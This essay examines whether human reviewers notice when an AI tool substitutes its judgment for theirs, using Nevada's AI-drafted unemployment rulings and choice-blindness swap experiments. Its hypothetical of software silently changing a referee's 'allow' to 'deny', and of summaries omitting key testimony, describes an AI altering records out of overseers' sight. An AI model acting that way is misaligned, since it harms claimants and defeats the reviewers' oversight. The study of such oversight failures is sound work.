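# Can human overseers notice when AI has substituted its judgment for theirs?

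## What it would take for an overseer to notice

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, called the overseer or reviewer, must approve, correct or reject what an AI system recommends or does. When an output takes effect only after this review, the arrangement has a human in the loop. It assumes that overseers will notice substitution, which occurs when the AI's judgment takes the place of their own where theirs should decide. However, the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), has warned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself produce better outcomes.

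Nevada's unemployment appeals are a good working example. When someone appeals a denial of benefits by the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), a state employee called a referee holds a hearing. Until recently, the referee then wrote the decision. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (March 2026) describes a new procedure in which a Google-run AI tool reviews the hearing and documents, checks the law and writes a ruling that the referee must sign off on. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) adds that hearings take place on Zoom and the tool works from a transcript. Officials say the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, and human review can add 10 to 30 more. The department has since rolled out the tool, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion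 piece in The Nevada Independent. The department's own account, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), says referees keep full authority over every decision.

Suppose a warehouse worker quit after his employer moved him to night shifts, the department refused him benefits, and a referee has to rule on whether he had good reason to leave. The AI's judgment could replace the referee's in three different ways.

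### Altered records, approved drafts and prior advice

In an altered record, software changes the referee's decision after she has made it. Suppose she hears a case, finds for the worker and enters "allow". A tool that turns her notes into formal prose might then soften a finding until it supports the opposite result. A week later, she opens the file and sees "deny" above her name. Nothing in the published descriptions of the Nevada procedure works like this, but psychologists can easily reproduce it in a laboratory by showing people an option they did not choose as if they had chosen it. This is called a swap, and the original experiment used photographs of faces.

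With an approved draft, the AI writes the text and a person adopts it as her own, as Nevada's referees do with rulings. Besides the outcome, a ruling contains dozens of smaller judgments, such as which testimony to mention, whom to believe, and which clause of the statute matters. A referee writing the ruling herself would make all of these judgments, but when she reviews a draft, she makes only the ones she stops to consider. She sat through the hearing, so she may well have a view on the outcome and hesitate to approve a draft that contradicts it. She is much less likely to have a view on how the fourth paragraph should characterize the employer's evidence.

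Prior advice works earlier still, because the recommendation is on the screen before she has made up her mind. She sees "deny", reads the transcript with that in view, and concludes "deny". In an obvious sense the conclusion is hers, since she read the evidence and reached it. The advice need not name an outcome. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's benefits department is testing a model that picks which claims to review, while staff make all the decisions. A caseworker who knows why she was given a file already has a hint that something is wrong with it.

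A summary can have the same effect by leaving things out. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) gives the example of AI-written case summaries for judges. The summary may omit a detail that the particular judge would have thought crucial, with no sign that anything is missing. If the warehouse worker testified that he had a sick child to look after at night and the summary omits this, the referee who relies on the summary can't weigh it.

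Only the altered record leaves an earlier judgment to compare with. The referee decided "allow" and the file has "deny", so whether she notices the difference has a definite answer. Most of an approved draft has no earlier version. When the referee receives advice before ruling, the only possible comparison is with the ruling she would have given without it, which doesn't exist.

That limits what anyone can infer from one kind of experiment about another. A referee who caught every altered ruling might still be swayed by advice given before she ruled, because there would be no discrepancy to catch. And people who miss a swapped photograph might still review drafts well, because a reviewer knows that she didn't write the draft and that her job is to check it, while nobody tells the participants in a swap experiment that there is anything to check.

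### Five steps to noticing an altered decision

Suppose the file really has changed from "allow" to "deny". For the referee to put it right, five things have to happen.

1. She forms a judgment. It has to be definite enough for something to contradict it. If she found the case a toss-up and typed "allow" to clear her desk, "deny" has little to clash with. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), a paper on swap experiments, raises this possibility: people who are unsure or indifferent may change their minds or just accept the other option.

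2. She remembers it. A week has passed and she has heard other appeals. The false entry might also do damage of its own. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) draws the parallel with older research on misleading information, where a false detail that people meet after an event may distort their memory of the event or make it harder to reach.

3. She compares her memory with what is in front of her. An excellent memory is no use if she signs without reading the outcome line. Glassman and colleagues observe that design guidelines give users ways to dismiss or repair AI output they dislike, and that all of this is idle until the user notices the output in question.

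4. She blames the record and not herself. A mismatch has two explanations, and one of them is that she ticked the wrong box, or is confusing this worker with another. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* points out that when an experimenter swaps a card by sleight of hand, a participant who trusts her own memory has to doubt the workings of the physical world. Office software commands less faith than that, but an official file still carries some weight against a vague recollection.

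5. She speaks up. This costs time and perhaps some embarrassment, and she may have to accuse a colleague or a system that her director has praised in public.

The questionnaire in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* shows how the last two steps, blaming the record and speaking up, can fail separately. It gave participants who had noticed a swap but said nothing a list of possible reasons. A participant who thought they had pressed the wrong key would have failed to blame the record. One who hesitated to mention the mismatch, didn't care, or assumed it was part of the experiment would have failed to speak up, but may have known exactly what they chose.

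The referee objects only if she completes every step, so small failure rates compound. If she had a 90 percent chance (an invented figure) of completing each step after completing the previous ones, she would object to about 59 percent of altered rulings. An outsider who sees only whether she objected cannot tell which step failed, and the remedy depends on that. A saved copy of her original entry would help a referee who had forgotten it, but not one who was afraid of looking difficult.

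Why an overseer stayed silent may not matter to whoever relies on the output. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) makes this argument about people whose ratings of AI answers serve as training data. The rating platform stores only the label, so a rater who notices a swap and lets it pass leaves the same data as one who never noticed. A signed ruling likewise doesn't show whether the judge noticed a substitution.

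Psychologists use the term choice blindness when people fail to report that a choice presented as their own has been swapped for another. The experimenter usually observes only that the person said nothing, which can result from a failure at any of the five steps, not just a failure of perception. Detection is concurrent if the person reports the swap when it appears, retrospective if they report it only later, usually when the experimenter asks at the end, and covert if they notice it without saying so at the time. A retrospective report is hard to interpret because the person may have noticed the swap at once and kept quiet, or may have worked it out only when asked.

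Confabulation means sincerely giving a reason that did not cause one's decision. Suppose the referee ruled "allow" but her file now says "deny". If the referee is asked to explain the "deny", she may talk fluently about the worker's failure to try the new shift, which can't be the reason for her decision because she ruled the other way. Confabulation can also happen without a swap. A referee who turned down an appeal because she was tired, but sincerely cites the statute, is confabulating about a decision she really made. Someone who notices the swap and makes up a justification to be polite is not confabulating, because she doesn't believe what she is saying. Someone whose mind has changed may not be confabulating either, since her reasons for the new opinion may be accurate.

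### What changes when there is no earlier decision

The chain looks different for the other two forms of substitution.

| Step | Approved draft | Prior advice |
|---|---|---|
| Form a judgment | Optional: she can read and sign without first deciding the case | Happens, but only after the advice has reached her |
| Remember it | Matters only for points she settled at the hearing | Drops out: there is no earlier judgment |
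| Compare | She checks the draft against testimony, documents and law | Drops out: the unadvised ruling does not exist |
| Blame the record | She knows the tool wrote it, but must decide which of them misread the case | Reverses: she would have to doubt her own judgment |
| Speak up | She edits or rejects, and may have to write the ruling herself | Drops out unless she has come to doubt herself |

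Approved drafts also create a memory problem that the five steps do not cover. Nevada's rulings can end up in court, where someone might ask the referee months later whether a remark about the worker's credibility was hers or the tool's. To answer, she needs source memory, which is memory of where an idea, text or decision came from rather than of its content. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading theory of source memory, which holds that memories don't record their own source, so people infer it from qualities such as visual detail, setting and any trace of the mental effort of producing the thing. When those cues are weak, people rely on how familiar or fluent the content feels. AI drafting ought to weaken the cues, because the tool's sentences sit in the same document as the person's own, in the same style, and the person may have edited half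 of them.

Prior advice is the hardest of the three to catch from the inside. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, imagine two forensic analysts who name the same suspect, one after reading an AI's suggested match and the other after exploring the evidence without any recommendation. Their answers are identical and both are right. What may differ is how much evidence each analyst takes to be enough, and Benk and Miller measure that with signal detection theory, a framework that separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to say yes. Applied to the referee, let H be the share of bad claims that she denies and F the share of good claims that she denies. Then

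d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. The quantity d′ is her sensitivity, and c is her threshold: the lower it is, the less evidence she needs before she denies. A referee who denies 84 percent of bad claims and 16 percent of good ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. One who denies 93 percent of bad claims and 31 percent of good ones has nearly the same d′, with a c of about −0.5. She is just as discerning, and almost twice as likely to turn away a worker with a good claim.

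If months of "deny" recommendations raised a referee's denial rate from 16 percent to 31 percent, no single ruling would look odd to her. She could find out only by comparing a long run of rulings she made with advice to a run she had made without it, which a reviewer looking at one file cannot do.

### "Not mine" and "wrong"

An overseer can object to a ruling because it is not the decision she made or would have made, or because it is mistaken. Either objection can apply without the other. Suppose the referee misreads the statute and enters "deny", so that the ruling is her own but mistaken. If the software then changes the entry to "allow", as the law requires, the ruling becomes correct but is no longer hers. She would catch the change by comparing the ruling with her memory of what she entered, but not by checking it against the law.

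Choice blindness concerns the "not mine" question. Automation bias, which means following a machine's recommendation when other available information shows that it is wrong, concerns whether the overseer notices a bad output. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, the provision on human oversight, singles out automation bias by name. Much of the thinking about oversight also focuses on bad outputs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's task as detecting inaccurate or unfair outputs, regardless of whose judgment they express. Glassman and colleagues include both concerns when they write of AI choices that are "not right, or not right for them".

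Whether a ruling reflects the referee's own judgment can matter even when the ruling isn't wrong, because many questions in a benefit appeal have no single correct answer. Two careful referees could disagree about whether a move to night shifts is reason enough to quit, or whether a supervisor's account is believable, without either making a mistake. If an AI tool settles such questions the same way in thousands of cases, outcomes can shift substantially without a single ruling that a reviewer could mark as an error. Where a question does have one correct answer, it perhaps matters little whose judgment the ruling reflects, and a referee who threw out every draft that differed from her first impression would discard the tool's good corrections along with its errors.

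Nevada's contract with Google required a 90 percent success rate, meaning that state workers deemed the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. That requirement would not reveal whether the tool had substituted its judgment for a worker's, because a worker can deem a decision correct without knowing whether she would have reached it herself.

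## Experiments that secretly swap a person's choice

In swap experiments, researchers secretly alter the record of what a participant chose. They know the original choice, so there is no doubt about which swaps the participant missed. Psychologists have run these experiments on faces, jam, moral opinions, pensions and police lineups. People catch between about one in ten and nine in ten of the swaps, depending on the material, the procedure and how hard the researchers press for an answer afterwards.

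### The 2005 face experiment

The first published swap experiment came from Lund University in Sweden. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, told 120 people that the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. An experimenter showed each participant 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women's faces, holding up one pair at a time, and the participant pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table and asked why the participant had picked that face.

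In three of those six cases (the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs), the participant was handed the wrong photograph. The experimenter had hidden a copy of the other photograph behind each visible one, and hid the switch with a moving sleeve. The faces were out of sight for about two seconds. The participant then picked up a photograph of the woman they had not chosen and had to explain what they liked about her.

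Johansson and colleagues varied how long people could look at each pair (two seconds, five seconds or as long as they wanted) and how alike the faces were. Independent raters had scored likeness from 1 to 10, giving the similar pairs an average of 5.7 and the dissimilar pairs 3.4.

The researchers excluded two participants who saw through a badly performed trick, leaving 118 people and 354 swaps. Participants caught 46 of the swaps at the time, or 13 percent, even though any sign that they had noticed something wrong counted as a catch. Unlimited viewing time helped a little, but even with dissimilar faces, people given that time caught no more than 27 percent of the swaps at the time. How alike the two faces were made no difference overall, which is odd because dissimilar pairs should have been easier if people were simply mixing up the two women.

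Near the end, the experimenter told everyone who had not yet voiced suspicion about a hypothetical study in which photographs were secretly switched. Of the participants who had missed every swap, 84 percent believed they would notice such a switch. An official who assures a legislature that referees would spot an altered ruling is making the same kind of prediction and probably has no better evidence for it.

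### Why summaries of the same experiment disagree

Later papers give different totals for this experiment, largely because detections can be counted in several ways. After the last pair of photographs, the experimenter asked participants what they thought of the study, whether anything had seemed odd, and whether anything was strange about the photographs. The experimenter then explained the trick and asked if they had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes looked through the photographs and pointed out the ones they suspected. Johansson and colleagues accepted these late reports even from people who also pointed to photographs they really had chosen. Including the late reports doubles the detection rate to 26 percent.

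Participants in the original study by Johansson and colleagues detected 26 percent of swaps. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites this as 26 percent of participants, which is a different quantity because each participant had three chances. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014) says that 70 percent of the swaps remained undetected at the end, which would put detection at 30 percent. Because someone who catches one swap starts watching for more, the original paper also gives lower rates that exclude everything after a person's first catch. In an earlier computer version with five swaps per person, this correction cut detection from 32 to 20 percent.

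These measures gave very different results in an experiment that Taya and colleagues ran in Singapore. On a computer, they swapped five choices for each of 32 people. Participants caught 27 of the 160 swaps (17 percent) at the time, and 12 of the 32 people (37.5 percent) caught at least one. Counting answers to a written question about whether there had been any problems with the task raised the share of people to 75 percent. When the researchers then described two groups, one of which had seen swapped faces, 81 percent placed themselves in that group. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these later answers may be guesses, and they based their analysis on the swaps caught at the time.

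The late totals depend heavily on how much the experimenter reveals. Johansson and colleagues note that they would have recorded only one late detection if they had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd. For oversight, the concurrent rate is usually more useful, because a referee is not normally told that someone may have changed her rulings and then asked whether she noticed.

### From faces to jam, opinions and pensions

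Researchers have since applied the method to everyday choices, some of which matter much more to people than which of two strangers is prettier.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, set up a tasting stand in a Lund supermarket and posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea. Each of 180 shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell. For one of the two comparisons, the experimenters turned over the jars, which had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle. They then asked the shopper to try her preferred sample again and explain her choice, but gave her the one she had rejected, from what looked like the same jar.

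Shoppers objected at once to 14.4 percent of the jam swaps and 13.8 percent of the tea swaps. The published detection totals are higher, at 33.3 and 32.2 percent, because they also count shoppers who reported a swap at the end and those who said the second sample was stronger, weaker or sweeter but still took it for the one they had chosen. Without that last group, the totals drop to about 21 percent. By the same rule, a referee who thought her ruling was harsher than she remembered but signed it anyway would count as having detected the change.

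The paired flavors were clearly different. One pair was cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, and another was mango tea and a tea that smelled of Pernod, an aniseed liqueur. Shoppers caught no more than a fifth of these swaps immediately and fewer than half by any measure. They didn't find the samples hard to tell apart, and rated them about as easy to distinguish after missing a swap as after a comparison with no swap.

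Half of the shoppers knew they would take home whichever product they chose, which the researchers expected to make them more careful. It made no difference for jam. For tea, shoppers expecting a gift caught 19.6 percent of the swaps, while the others caught 46.3 percent. Hall and colleagues think the shoppers not expecting a gift probably over-reported swaps, but they also consider that people may be less inclined to complain when they are getting a gift. Either way, the stakes were low, since the gift was only a packet of tea.

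Moral opinions are a harder test. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements on a clipboard from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated abstract principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When the participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there, exposing a new version that reversed the meaning of two of the statements the participant would discuss. The ratings stayed the same, so a person who had firmly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to agree just as firmly that it should be permitted. She read the statement aloud, the experimenter repeated her apparent position,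 and she explained it.

People did better here than with faces or jam. They immediately caught 33.8 percent of the reversed principles and 48.6 percent of the reversed issues, and later reports raised the totals to 44.4 and 50.0 percent. (The paper's combined figures for the two groups don't add up, so the separate ones are safer.) Of the participants, 69 percent missed at least one of their two reversals. People were better at catching a reversal when they held a strong view on that statement, but those who had marked the very end of the scale still missed 31 percent. People who described their moral opinions in general as strong were no better at catching reversals.

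Almost none of the participants who noticed a reversal suspected the clipboard. They assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. They could still correct their answers because the experimenter was there to accept the change. A referee who reacted the same way would fix her own ruling but leave the software that had altered it running.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, applied the method to voters in a close Swedish general election. The researchers asked participants how they meant to vote and surveyed them on issues that divided the left and right coalitions. They then used sleight of hand to alter the answers, placing each person in the opposite camp, and invited participants to discuss the result. Participants detected no more than 22 percent of the altered answers, about half the rate in the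 moral survey.

The experiments above each replaced one simple answer with another. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) changed one part of a larger decision, which is closer to altering one finding in a long ruling. They modeled their materials on real Irish pension brochures and recruited 100 people on university campuses, 98 of whom finished. Participants built a portfolio of three to six funds from a list of ten to twelve. About five seconds after they handed in the form, the portfolio appeared on a screen, and they explained why they had chosen each fund. Each participant completed five rounds. In the second, the experimenters swapped one fund for another of similar risk, and in the fourth, they swapped one for a fund that was much riskier or much safer.

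Of the 98 participants, 24 caught the swap in the second round, and the experiment ended for them there. Of the 74 who went on to the fourth round, 25 caught the swap in that round. Participants therefore caught 49 of the 172 swaps they faced, or 28.5 percent. McLaughlin and Somerville also calculate an upper limit of 37.2 percent (73 of 196), the figure in their abstract, by assuming that the 24 would have caught the later swap too. Only six detections came late. People who spent longer on the task and people who knew more about finance caught more swaps, which is mildly encouraging for expert reviewers. But the pension was hypothetical, and no one stood to lose money.

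Sauerland and colleagues tested whether higher stakes help people notice a swap, with 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16. The pupils chose between pairs of objects, such as two classroom chairs. Some believed that their headmaster would use their answers to decide what to change at their school, while the others were told nothing about their school. A computer then displayed the rejected chair as the chosen one. Pupils who thought the choice would affect their school caught 11.1 percent of the swaps at once, and the rest caught 9.5 percent. The experiment therefore found no sign that people become vigilant as soon as a choice has consequences, but with one swap per pupil it was too small to rule out a moderate effect (the 95 percent confidence interval around the 11.1 percent runs from about 2 to 21).

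### Eyewitnesses and altered testimony

An eyewitness identification resembles a referee's ruling more closely than any of these. It affects someone else, goes into a file, and the witness may not see it again for days. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which participants watched films of staged crimes, picked people out of photo lineups and came back 48 hours later to explain their decisions. When the experimenters presented a face that the participant hadn't picked, 32 percent of the swaps drew an immediate objection, which would have been the most useful kind. Questions at the end raised total detection to 61 percent.

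Witnesses have done much better than this in other experiments. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) summarizes experiments with filmed crimes and lineups in which either none of the participants or only 6 percent accepted a swapped identification. It also describes a study in which people reported their own past misbehavior and accepted only 10 percent of the altered answers. The experimenter in that study had left the room with the questionnaire for ten minutes, which Stille and colleagues suspect made tampering easier to imagine.

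Detection also depends on the kind of change. Sagana and colleagues cite a field study in which some witnesses picked a face from a lineup and, minutes later, saw a different face presented as their pick. They caught 18 to 29 percent of these swaps. Other witnesses, who had decided that the person they were looking for was not in the lineup, were then told they had identified someone, and they caught this change 82 to 88 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller in the 2018 experiment, which had a 48-hour delay.

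Changing "allow" to "deny" looks more like changing "nobody" to "that man" than like swapping one face for another, so a referee might be fairly good at catching it. A reworded finding halfway down the ruling would be harder to catch. The moral survey is a reason for caution, though, because changing agreement to disagreement is also a change of category, and participants accepted about half of those reversals.

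Stille and colleagues' own experiment altered witness testimony. They showed 54 volunteers a four-minute film of a kidnapping and asked how far they agreed with 20 statements, such as that the older man wore glasses. While each participant worked on the second page, an experimenter peeled a sticker off the first and forged new marks on the scales underneath. Each person had three altered answers in all. When discussing their answers, participants corrected 61 percent of the altered ones. But only three people said that an answer was not theirs, and another five voiced suspicion at the end. Others who made corrections attributed the error to misreading or carelessness.

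Participants corrected the record about three times in five, but only 8 of the 54 (15 percent) suspected that someone had changed it.

### Warning people in advance

If people miss swaps because it doesn't occur to them that a record might be wrong, a warning should help. Sagana and colleagues tested this on 119 participants, most of them psychology students. The participants watched four filmed crimes, tried to identify each culprit, and returned 48 hours later to justify their decisions as if to a judge. For two of the four culprits, the experimenters presented a face that the participant had not chosen. One group read beforehand that procedural errors can occur in eyewitness identification. A second group read the same warning only after seeing all the faces. A third group also read the warning late, along with a fuller account of how the wrong person might end up on trial. The control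 group read no warning.

Across all four groups, participants caught 18.9 percent of the swaps at once and 60.9 percent by the end. None of the warnings raised the final total above the control group's. The fuller warning did worse than the short one given at the same point, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The early warning did appear to help people notice swaps sooner. The published odds imply that people who read it caught roughly 31 percent of the swaps at once, compared with about 14 percent in each group warned later.

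This effect on timing is uncertain. The late-warning groups had not yet read anything when they first saw the swapped faces, so they were in the same position as the control group. The control group caught about 19 percent, which was not statistically significantly different from the early-warning group. An early warning may prompt some people to object sooner, but there is no evidence that it makes more people object in the end.

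The final questionnaire may have hidden a real benefit of the warnings, because everyone read in it that some participants had seen faces other than the ones they identified. That is a stronger hint than any of the warnings. Sagana and colleagues suggest that without such a hint, total detection might be much lower, close to the share of swaps that people catch at once. In McLaughlin and Somerville's pension experiment, half of the participants read in the briefing sheet that employers might use automatic enrollment to change workers' pension choices without consent. This subtler hint had almost no relation to whether they caught a swap.

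All of these warnings were vague. Sagana and colleagues kept theirs vague on purpose, because police investigators rarely know which records contain errors. An agency that audits an AI tool could give its referees a more specific warning, such as how often the tool had changed a finding and in what sort of case. These experiments did not test whether a more specific warning would work better.

### The rates side by side

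The table converts every result into the share of swaps detected, including those that the original papers report as "blindness". Percentages are rounded.

| Choice and study | Sample | Delay | Caught at once | Reported only later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Johansson and colleagues | 118 adults, Sweden | About 2 seconds | 13% | 13% | 26% |
| Faces, Taya and colleagues | 32 adults, Singapore | Seconds | 17% | Counted by person only | 75% of people |
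| Jam, Hall and colleagues | 180 shoppers, Sweden | Seconds | 14% | 6%, plus 12% who remarked only on a changed taste | 33% |
| Tea, same study | Same shoppers | Seconds | 14% | 7%, plus 12% who remarked only on a changed smell | 32% |
| Moral principles, Hall and colleagues | 81 passers-by, Sweden | Minutes | 34% | 11% | 44% |
| Current moral issues, same study | 79 passers-by, Sweden | Minutes | 49% | 1% | 50% |
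| Political answers, Hall and colleagues | Voters, Sweden | Same session | Not separated | Not separated | At most 22% |
| Pension funds, McLaughlin and Somerville | 98 adults, Ireland | About 5 seconds | Nearly all of the total | Six cases | 29% to 37% |
| School furniture, Sauerland and colleagues | 87 pupils, Germany | Under a second | About 10% | About 46% | About 56% |
| Lineup faces, earlier experiment in Sagana and colleagues | Viewers of staged crimes | 48 hours | 32% | 29% | 61% |
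| Lineup faces, 2018 experiment in Sagana and colleagues | 119 students, Netherlands | 48 hours | 19% | 42% | 61% |
| Testimony about a film, Stille and colleagues | 54 adults, Sweden | Minutes | 61% corrected | Five people | 61%, few suspecting tampering |

Delay explains surprisingly little of the variation in detection rates. In one lineup experiment, people caught more swaps at the time, even after a 48-hour delay, than people who had viewed the photographs for two seconds. The moral survey and the altered testimony had the highest rates of concurrent detection, and in both the experimenter restated the person's supposed answer aloud and readily accepted corrections. That may have helped as much as the subject matter did. An office could easily do something similar, for example by having the system display "You have denied this claim" before the referee signs.

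None of these figures measures the share of altered rulings that a referee would catch. Johansson and colleagues write that they have "no doubt" that most people would have spotted the switches immediately if the experiment had been presented as a detection task, and a referee's job is, at least officially, a detection task. But a referee who reopens a ruling she finished last week is probably not checking whether it is still the one she entered, and in that moment she is much more like the participants. She might also go years between altered records, whereas one choice in five was swapped in the face experiment.

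The experiments show that a person can make a clear choice, receive a different one moments later, and talk about it as though it were their own. The replications need to test whether people who say nothing have always failed to notice the swap. Separate experiments are needed for cases where a person approves an AI's draft or gets its advice before deciding, because there is no earlier choice to swap.

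### What happens after someone accepts a swap

An undetected swap might do no harm beyond the one record if the person's own view didn't change, because she would give her original answer if asked again. Several experiments have tested whether people's views change by asking them again.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had 40 people choose between faces in 15 pairs, twice, with three swaps in the first round and none in the second. People chose the same face again 93.3 percent of the time when there had been no swap, and 56.6 percent of the time after a swap. Among people who had missed the swap, the figure was 43.8 percent, so they chose the face they had originally rejected more than half the time.

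The 43.8 percent probably overstates the effect, because people with only a slight preference are presumably more likely both to miss a swap and to change their minds without one. The 56.6 percent avoids this problem because it covers all the swaps, including the ones people caught, and the swaps were assigned at random. Johansson and colleagues also checked whether people had come to like the rejected face by looking at it for longer. In a second experiment, participants held a photograph for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. They went back to their original choice 78 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for people who had been through a swap, so the effect depended on believing they had chosen the face, not just on looking at it.

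With faces, at least, the change seems to fade. Taya and colleagues had participants rate every face at the end of the session, and 25 of them rated the faces again online about two weeks later. On the first day, people who had explained a genuine choice rated the face they chose 0.91 standard deviations above the one they rejected. After a swap, the gap was 0.38. Two weeks later the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.58 for genuine choices and 0.55 for swapped ones.

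Studies conflict on whether swapping people's answers changes their political attitudes. In the Swedish election study, Hall and colleagues asked people again how they intended to vote after they had discussed their altered answers, and Johansson and colleagues describe the influence on those intentions as strong. An Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), found no change in how people intended to vote. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reports that false feedback on a survey made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily". People may not vote the way they say they will a few minutes after a survey, and these results give little reason to think that a single swap changes anyone's political allegiance.

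Memory is the most troubling case for oversight, because a referee's recollection may be the only other evidence of what she decided. After the discussion in Stille and colleagues' experiment, participants answered new questions about the kidnapping film and were told to rely on what they remembered seeing. Where they had accepted an altered answer, 68 percent of their new answers moved toward the alteration, while only 19 percent of unaltered answers changed at all. But this all took place in one sitting, and some participants may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just told the experimenter. Stille and colleagues hesitate to infer a lasting change in memory.

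Lineup experiments differ on whether people later adopt a swapped identification. In an online study by Cochran and colleagues, 54 percent of the people who had missed a swap picked someone different when they saw the lineup again, and 57 percent of those changes followed the swap, or about three in ten of the people who had missed it. In one of the experiments where hardly anyone accepted a swap, only two of 37 participants changed their identification when they returned after 24 hours, and neither chose the substituted face.

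People who corrected a forged answer may still have been influenced by it. When Stille and colleagues' participants re-marked the scale, only 17 percent of their corrections matched the original mark exactly, while 64 percent were off in the direction of the forgery. The average shift was small, about 8 millimeters on a 96-millimeter line. Most of the original marks were also close to one end of the line, which left little room to miss except toward the forged answer. The study had no comparison group re-marking unaltered answers, so it is hard to know how much of the shift came from the forgery and how much from imprecise marking.

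## Studies of the reasons people give for their decisions

The referee's reasons, like her signature, don't prove that she made the decision herself. She might be able to explain why the warehouse worker's claim should fail, and cite details from the hearing, without having weighed the case. Participants in the swap experiments gave explanations like this for choices they had never made. Some psychologists argue that people's explanations of their real choices are often no better.

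### The identical stockings

The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what they presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence choices by changing how garments smelled. They guess that shoppers like to look at everything before choosing, which favors whatever they see last.

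In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Averaged over eight such cues, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the related answer (here, "Tide") from 10 to 20 percent. Students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could still recall them.

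Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people work out what would plausibly have caused such a choice. Their explanations are correct only when the real cause is obvious.

If that is how people arrive at their reasons, an outsider should be able to guess them. An experiment with 152 students fits this prediction. They read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown, and some got a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene. But 86 percent of those who read the description said it added to the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted nearly the same effect. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*,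 a Lund dissertation on choice blindness and the brain, Vogel (2024) likewise argues that people interpret their own behavior with the same mechanisms they use to interpret other people's.

On this account, a referee who writes that the employer's witness was more believable may be giving the reason any colleague would give after reading the file. That may also be her true reason, but she would probably write the same thing if it weren't.

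### Does a wrong reason mean no inner access?

These experiments compare groups, so they can't show that any particular person's explanation was wrong. If 10 percent of students would have named the target word anyway, about half of those who named it after seeing the cue would have done so without it. The student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the cues may have been only part of the cause, and that participants may have been correct that something else mattered more. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

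The experiments also don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in general. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to be mistaken, though their own predictions about what would influence people turned out no better than the participants' reports. The stockings were identical, so participants could not correctly cite a difference in quality. A referee has testimony and documents that differ from case to case, so she has much better material for an accurate explanation.

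*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a philosophical objection that the experiments look for the wrong thing, because skeptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper could be unaware that the position of the stockings had swayed her and still know that she felt each pair, hesitated between two and settled on the last. The paper also distinguishes introspection from reasoning and from looking back, which is what people do when asked to explain a past choice. These arguments may well defend introspection against the stocking experiment, but they do much less to defend written reasons, which are usually composed after the decision. An agency worried about AI advice also wants to know about exactly the kind of outside cause that the shopper missed.

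Someone might also guess the right cause without any inner access to it, or have access and describe it badly, so the accuracy of an explanation doesn't establish whether the person had access. The psychologist Peter White therefore judged the original proposal untestable as it stood. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) quotes him at length.

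### Comparing reasons for real and swapped choices

A swap avoids the problem with comparing groups, because the experimenter knows what each person chose. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* quotes a man in the original face experiment who said he liked the woman's earrings. The woman he had actually chosen wore none, so the earrings cannot have been his reason.

Someone who has both photographs can easily spot such slips. Johansson and colleagues wanted to know whether the explanations themselves differ when the choice is not the speaker's own. In the 2005 experiment, raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. The 2006 paper used new explanations from 80 people who went through much the same procedure. After removing the swaps that people caught and a few unusable recordings, the researchers had 228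 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones.

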